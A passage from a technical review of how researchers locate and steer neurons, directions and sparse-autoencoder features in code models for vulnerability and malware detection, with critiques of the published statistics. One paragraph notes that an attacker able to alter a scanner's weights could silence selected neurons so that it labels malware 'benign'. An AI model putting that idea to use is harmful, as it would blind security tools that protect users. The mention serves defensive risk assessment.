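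The same experiments gave a very different result for whole layers and attention heads. With one of the two selection methods, removing the components selected for another task hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the components selected for the task itself. These experiments included Gemma-2-2b, the model from which Al Atiiq and colleagues removed whole layers. The drop in recall they found is therefore weak evidence that those layers specialise in vulnerabilities.

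Side effects also depend on which layer the neurons are in. Akhtar and colleagues amplified 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 of a small model by a factor of 2.5, and the fluency of its poetry fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 didn't affect its arithmetic. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a change in layer 8 passes through every later layer, while the arithmetic is already complete by layer 21. A lack of side effects is therefore less impressive for neurons near the output.

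### Controls for a code classifier

Yavuz's capitals study shows that even a good random control can't establish content. A study of malware or vulnerability neurons needs several controls.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test files | Choose the neurons on one set of files and measure the effect on another | An effect that came from luck in the selection |
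| Matched random neurons | Apply the same change to random neurons, equal in number and layer | A model that any disturbance would affect |
| Activity-matched neurons | Draw random neurons with similar typical activations | An effect due only to silencing very active neurons |
| Values from both classes | Replace activations with values from the same class, then from the other | A constant contribution, or a general disruption |
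| Renamed identifiers | Change the names of variables and functions but not what the code does | Neurons that respond to names such as "payload" |
| Paired functions | Copy values from a repaired function into the run on its vulnerable version | Neurons that respond to a project's style or subject |
| Unrelated code task | Ask a different question about the same files, with the same answer words | Neurons that affect "yes" and "no", or code in general |

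Zhao and colleagues matched their random neurons by number and layer, which may not be enough. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared 26 features learned by a separate network with random features that were active about as often and as strongly. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), researchers moved random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by as many standard deviations as the selected ones, and the random changes had only about 1% of the effect. The size of the change alone therefore didn't explain the selected neurons' influence.

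The most direct test for content is to replace the neurons' activations with values from both classes. The table shows three hypothetical results for a set of neurons that lowers the margin of malicious files by 1.5 when silenced.

| Fall with values from other malicious files | Fall with values from benign files | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The neurons make a nearly constant contribution |
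| 0.1 | 0.9 | Their values differ between the classes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Their values are specific to each file, or any replacement disrupts the model |

Only the second result supports the claim that the neurons carry information about the class. That information could still be the file's length, so the replacement values should come from files of similar length.

Renaming has to be consistent across the file so the program still works, and the new names should use about as many tokens as the old ones. If the neurons raise the margin by 1.2 on the original files but by only 0.2 after renaming, they mostly respond to the names. Names from outside libraries have to stay the same, so this control can't show whether a neuron responds to the mere mention of a suspicious library.

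Paired functions share the same project, purpose and most of their text. But any edit might change the margin, so the researcher also needs pairs that differ by a harmless edit of similar size.

For the unrelated task, the researcher could ask the model whether each file defines a class. If silencing the neurons shifts the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by the same amount on this question as on the malware question, the neurons probably affect the choice of answer word. Asking a yes-or-no question about ordinary English text as well would distinguish neurons for reading code from neurons for answering any yes-or-no question.

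A set of neurons may also look special only because silencing it damages the whole model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends comparing interventions that reduce general language ability by the same amount. If silencing either of two sets reduces that ability equally, but silencing only one of them affects malware verdicts, general damage can't explain the difference.

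### When influence is enough

Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and others, that interpretability methods should be judged by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, a neuron that reliably changes a model's output is useful even if nobody knows what it represents.

For some purposes, it can be enough to show that a neuron influences a prediction, even if the neuron doesn't detect anything specific. An attacker who can alter a malware scanner's weights needs only to find neurons whose silencing makes it answer "benign". A neuron with the same activation on every input would work as well as one that detects malicious code. A defender assessing that risk can also rely on evidence of influence. Such evidence can help improve models too. Ji and colleagues trained only the weights attached to the few units that their models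 depend on for everything, and got larger gains in mathematics and safety than from training the whole model. The units didn't have to be specific to either subject.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test set is informative only if it holds on other inputs, and often it does not. They cite edits to models' stored facts that fail when someone rewords the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Their objection is especially relevant to malware because attackers change their code to avoid detection, so an intervention that relies on patterns in last year's packages could stop working on this year's.

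Despite this objection, some uses don't require proof of content. A security team can test the altered model on packages that appeared after the researchers chose the neurons, and keep testing it as new packages arrive. If the model stays accurate, the intervention is useful even if the neurons turn out to be constants. But the team would need evidence of content before telling anyone that the model had recognised malicious behaviour in a particular file.

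## Information a model holds about code and the features that control its answer

Researchers can also look for evidence of what a model knows about code by reading its activations without changing them. If a probe separates vulnerable from safe code better than the model's own answers do, the activations contain information that the model doesn't use when it answers. The speech experiments described earlier found a similar gap between probes and answers.

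Single neurons may be the wrong unit for finding this information. Suppose 100 neurons vary independently, and each is on average a tenth of a standard deviation more active on vulnerable code. Any one of them gives an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, but their sum gives 0.76. Scoring neurons one at a time would make all 100 look unimportant.

### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

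A direction is a list of weights, d, with one weight for each entry of the running representation x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, x · d. Melo and colleagues use the difference between class averages as the direction:

d = (mean x on vulnerable code) − (mean x on secure code)

They then scale d to a length of 1. A linear probe also defines a direction, with weights that come from training. To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the running representation:

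x′ = x + αd

α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α reverses the direction. Doubling a neuron's activation also adds a vector to x, but the size of that vector depends on how active the neuron is on the file. Steering adds the same vector to x for every file, so it can easily produce a common shift in the margins.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild x from a small number of active units, called features:

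f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input x as x̂, whereas the transcoders described earlier imitate a feed-forward layer. In both, σ sets most entries of f to zero. In Gemma-2-2b, x has 2,304 entries and a typical autoencoder has 16,384 features. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active features, in the hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing. Each feature has its own column of W_dec, a direction that researchers can use for steering.

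The reconstruction x̂ is never exact, and the information it loses may matter for security. *SAGE* (2026) argues that signs of vulnerability are weak and rare compared with syntax, so an autoencoder trained to minimise overall error tends to discard them.

### Ranking pairs without separating the classes

Melo and colleagues looked for a vulnerability direction in eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They used three collections of C code, containing 1,618, 423 and 4,101 pairs of a vulnerable sample and its repaired version. They computed the direction from some pairs and tested it on others.

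In the main analysis, the vulnerable version had the higher score in 87–88% of pairs through most of the network. Averages for different groups of models were 83–86%. But when a linear probe classified each sample in isolation, its AUROC peaked at only 0.648. A small nonlinear probe did no better.

These results are compatible, as three invented functions show.

| Function | Score of vulnerable version | Score of repaired version |
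|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than its repair in all three pairs. But across all nine pairings of a vulnerable version with a repaired one, the vulnerable version scores higher in only six, for an AUROC of 0.67. No threshold labels more than four of the six versions correctly. The scores differ much more between functions than between a function and its repair. Comparing two versions of the same function cancels what they share, such as the function's purpose and the programmer's style, but a probe given only one version can't make that comparison.

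The direction could therefore be useful in code review, where a proposed change comes with both versions of the code. It is much less useful for scanning a file that has no repaired version, which is the task in the neuron experiments.

Overlap between the classes also makes labels easy to change. The table assumes normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and equal numbers of vulnerable and secure functions. In each row, an intervention subtracts 0.5 from every margin.

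| Mean margins (vulnerable, secure) | AUROC | Labels that change | Recall on vulnerable code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.27, −0.27 | 65% | 19% | 61% → 41% | 61% → 59% |
| +1, −1 | 92% | 12% | 84% → 69% | 84% → 81% |
| +3, −3 | >99.9% | 0.3% | 99.9% → 99.4% | 99.9% → 99.7% |

Given the overlap that Melo and colleagues measured, this small shift changes almost a fifth of the labels and removes a third of the correct "vulnerable" answers, but lowers accuracy by only about one point. Many labels can therefore flip because the margins were close to zero, rather than because the intervention reached an important part of the model.

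It is uncertain what the direction represents. It may partly reflect edits in general, since every pair consists of code before and after an edit. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing security fixes with refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, but they found too few examples in C or C++. Length is another possible explanation, since the vulnerable code in the 1,618 pairs used for the main analysis was 20% longer on average. When they removed the effect of length, the isolated-sample probe had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66, so length is unlikely to explain the probe's result. This doesn't show how much length contributes to the ranking of pairs.

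Probes on the same activations were much better at distinguishing between types of weakness in vulnerable samples, with an average AUROC of about 0.91. This task is easier because code that copies memory differs from code that opens files, whether or not either is flawed.

### Probes compared with the model's own answers

In work that appeared at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wiryadi compared probes with the answers of the models they read. He trained one probe for each of five open models on Python functions with four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. He then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function.

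The probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61–67% of pairs, while the models' own YES and NO probabilities did so in 34–58%, depending on the model and prompt. The probe did better than every prompt in every model, but often only slightly. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the probe's lead was statistically significant only in DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which also failed to give a verdict more often than the other four.

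The model's activations seem to contain some security information that its answers don't reflect, though the probes still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly. The probes also had an advantage over the prompts because they learned from labelled examples. Training a classifier on the text of the same functions would show how much of the probes' lead comes from the labels rather than the activations.

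These figures are far below the 87–88% that Melo and colleagues report. Directions that Melo and colleagues learned from one family of bugs ranked 84% of pairs from other families correctly on average, so new types of weakness can't fully explain the gap. Wiryadi used a stricter split that kept each software project entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. He also worked on Python, and in preliminary runs his probes performed at chance on weaknesses found mainly in C and C++. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

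In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps on more familiar material. They trained a separate probe for each of nine types of weakness, using about 50 to 150 examples, and tested each probe on the type it was trained on. The prompts described the weakness and included two vulnerable and two secure examples.

| Model | Accuracy of prompted answers | Accuracy of linear probe |
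|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 49% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40% | 82% |

The 14B model's 40% accuracy partly reflects unusable answers, which count as wrong. The 7B model gave few unusable answers. It recognised 23% of vulnerable samples and 74% of secure ones, so it leaned toward "secure" and barely separated the classes. Moving its threshold would not have raised its accuracy to the probe's 79%. The probe used activations from a prompt that contained the four examples. Without them its accuracy fell to 68%, so some of the information depended on the prompt.

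### Predicting incorrect code and correcting it

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the sparse features that differed most between buggy and repaired Java functions. The best F1 score was 0.89, but that collection had only 90 bugs, which left about 36 functions for testing. On another collection the best score was 0.67, which is also the score for flagging every function in a balanced set as buggy.

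The same problem with F1 affects the best-known result on sparse features and code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) studied programs that Gemma-2-2b wrote for short Python exercises, using tests to decide whether each program was correct. This task differs from labelling existing code. One feature predicted incorrect programs with an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that it could serve as a reliable error alarm.

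Only 29.9% of the programs passed their tests, however, so calling every program incorrect would give an F1 of 0.824. The published rates fit a test of 388 programs, 272 of them incorrect. On those counts, the feature flagged 268 of the 272 incorrect programs and 113 of the 116 correct ones. Its AUROC was about 0.6, so it contained some information, but it flagged 98% of all programs, which makes it of little use for finding the incorrect ones.

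A feature for predicting correct programs had an F1 of only 0.504, but this beat the 0.460 that calling every program correct would give. The error feature did not beat its own trivial baseline. The share of correct programs explains the difference between the two features' F1 scores, so that difference does not support the researchers' inference that the model represents errors better than correctness.

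To test control, they steered the model with another feature, one that was active more often when the model went on to write a correct program. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. By the reconstructed counts, it fixed 11 programs and broke 17, so the pass rate fell from 29.9% to 28.4%.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. This would protect few of the programs that steering could damage, because at its published threshold the feature also flags 97% of the correct programs.

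The gap between predicting and controlling may arise because the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A feature could predict failure at that point by responding to the difficulty of the exercise, and changing the feature would not make the exercise easier. Adding more of the steering direction rarely corrected a mistake, but writing working code depended on that direction. When the researchers edited the weights so that no layer could write along it, 84% of correct programs broke, compared with 19% for a control direction.

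Experiments that are not specific to code show the same gap. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a coefficient used to select features with the measured effect of steering them. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and it had the wrong sign for 21–50% of task-feature pairs across the four sets of results. An attribution score predicted the effects of steering much better. This fits the evidence on neurons, where scores that included the gradient also worked better than activation alone.

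In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both reading information from a model and controlling its answer. They used medical triage in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the malware study. The model recognised 65 of 144 descriptions of dangerous cases, while a probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Strong steering along a direction corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. These counts exclude harmless cases, where a general push toward "dangerous" would cause false alarms.

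The probe's score probably overstates how much medical information the model holds. Physicians wrote 132 of the dangerous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only whether a physician had written the text would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

### Steering toward secure code

Steering has worked somewhat better for security than for correctness, although most of this evidence also concerns code that the model writes. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) first tried a task closer to classification, in which they showed Llama-3.1-8B a secure and an insecure version of the same code and asked it to choose the secure one. Adding a security direction in layers 13 to 15 made the model choose the secure version more often, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect.

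Pushing the model toward insecure choices had a larger effect than pushing it toward secure ones. Similarly, in NeuronLLM, lowering accuracy was easier than raising it. But if the model already chose the secure version most of the time, it had more secure choices that could change than insecure ones.

They then used the direction while six models wrote code, and the share of programs that passed both functional tests and security checks rose in every model, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting the direction should have lowered that share, but it didn't in Llama-3.1-8B or CodeLlama. The direction therefore seems to help, though security doesn't consistently rise and fall with it.

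Yu and colleagues steered the model only when a probe predicted that it was about to write vulnerable code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one version of the method raised the share of secure programs from 76.8% to 84.3% and the score on HumanEval, a test of whether code works, from 79.9% to 82.0%. Steering at every token instead raised the share of secure programs to 81.7% but lowered the HumanEval score to 77.0%. Predicting the problem did improve control in this case, because the researchers could use the prediction to decide when to intervene. The benefit was much smaller in the 14B model, where 87.8% of programs were already secure and the best version reached 88.5%.

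### Comparing neurons, directions and sparse features

Neurons are the network's own units, so using them requires no additional training and introduces no reconstruction error. Many researchers still prefer sparse features, partly because a single neuron can serve several functions. Sparse features don't fully solve that problem. For example, Tahimic and Cheng's error feature was linked to both words such as "None" and fragments of foreign languages.

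*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with sparse features on a task where Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The researchers held most units at their average values and checked how many had to keep their real values to preserve the model's preference. About 200 neurons were enough, roughly as few as with sparse features. They counted the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.

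Neurons looked much worse in earlier work partly because researchers used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output instead of its hidden units. Arora and colleagues found that using the output entries required about 100 times as many units. The choice of attribution method also mattered. Their method needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that removing neurons targeted the intended task about as precisely as removing sparse features. In Gemma-2-2b, removing the units selected for a task lowered its accuracy more than removing units selected for other tasks. The difference was 29.7% of the original accuracy for neurons and 28.3% for sparse features. The selection of neurons was less reliable, since across the models in the study, two attribution methods agreed on only about 16% of the neurons that either selected for a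 task.

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark that tests how well interpretability methods locate a particular piece of information inside a model. A method that learns directions from labelled examples did best, while sparse features generally did no better than single entries of the model's vectors. These entries are not feed-forward neurons, so the result doesn't show how the neurons in the malware study would compare. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse features can outperform simple steering methods, and disputes the low opinion of them that such results have encouraged.

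The triage study directly compares the side effects of steering with directions and with sparse features. Steering with 20 sparse features fixed none of the missed cases and broke none of the correct ones, even at double strength. This is weak evidence against sparse features in general, because Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active at each token, so it was hardly sparse. Researchers may be able to avoid features with bad side effects by screening them first. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that simple statistics predict how widely a feature's effects will spread, but the useful statistics differ between models.

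Directions also take little data and compute. Wendlinger and colleagues found that 50 pairs of secure and insecure code were enough for the direction to stabilize, and steering requires one vector addition per token. Sparse features take little work when someone has already published an autoencoder for the model, as Google did for Gemma 2. Basu and colleagues found none for Qwen2.5-7B and had to train their own.

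None of these units has been shown to transfer reliably between models. Melo and colleagues found similar results in all their models but computed a new direction for each. Yu and colleagues moved directions from Qwen2.5-Coder models to general Qwen2.5 models of the same size and structure. The share of secure programs rose from 75.3% to 78.0% in the 3B model, hardly changed in the 7B model and fell from 63.6% to 58.2% in the 14B model.

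Transfer from a base model to its instruction-tuned version is easier, because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Tahimic and Cheng's steering feature fixed 4.04% of incorrect programs before instruction tuning and still fixed 2.93% afterward. Neuron positions also carry over from a base model to its tuned version, but not between separately trained models, so a security team that wanted to use malware neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen would have to find them in each model.
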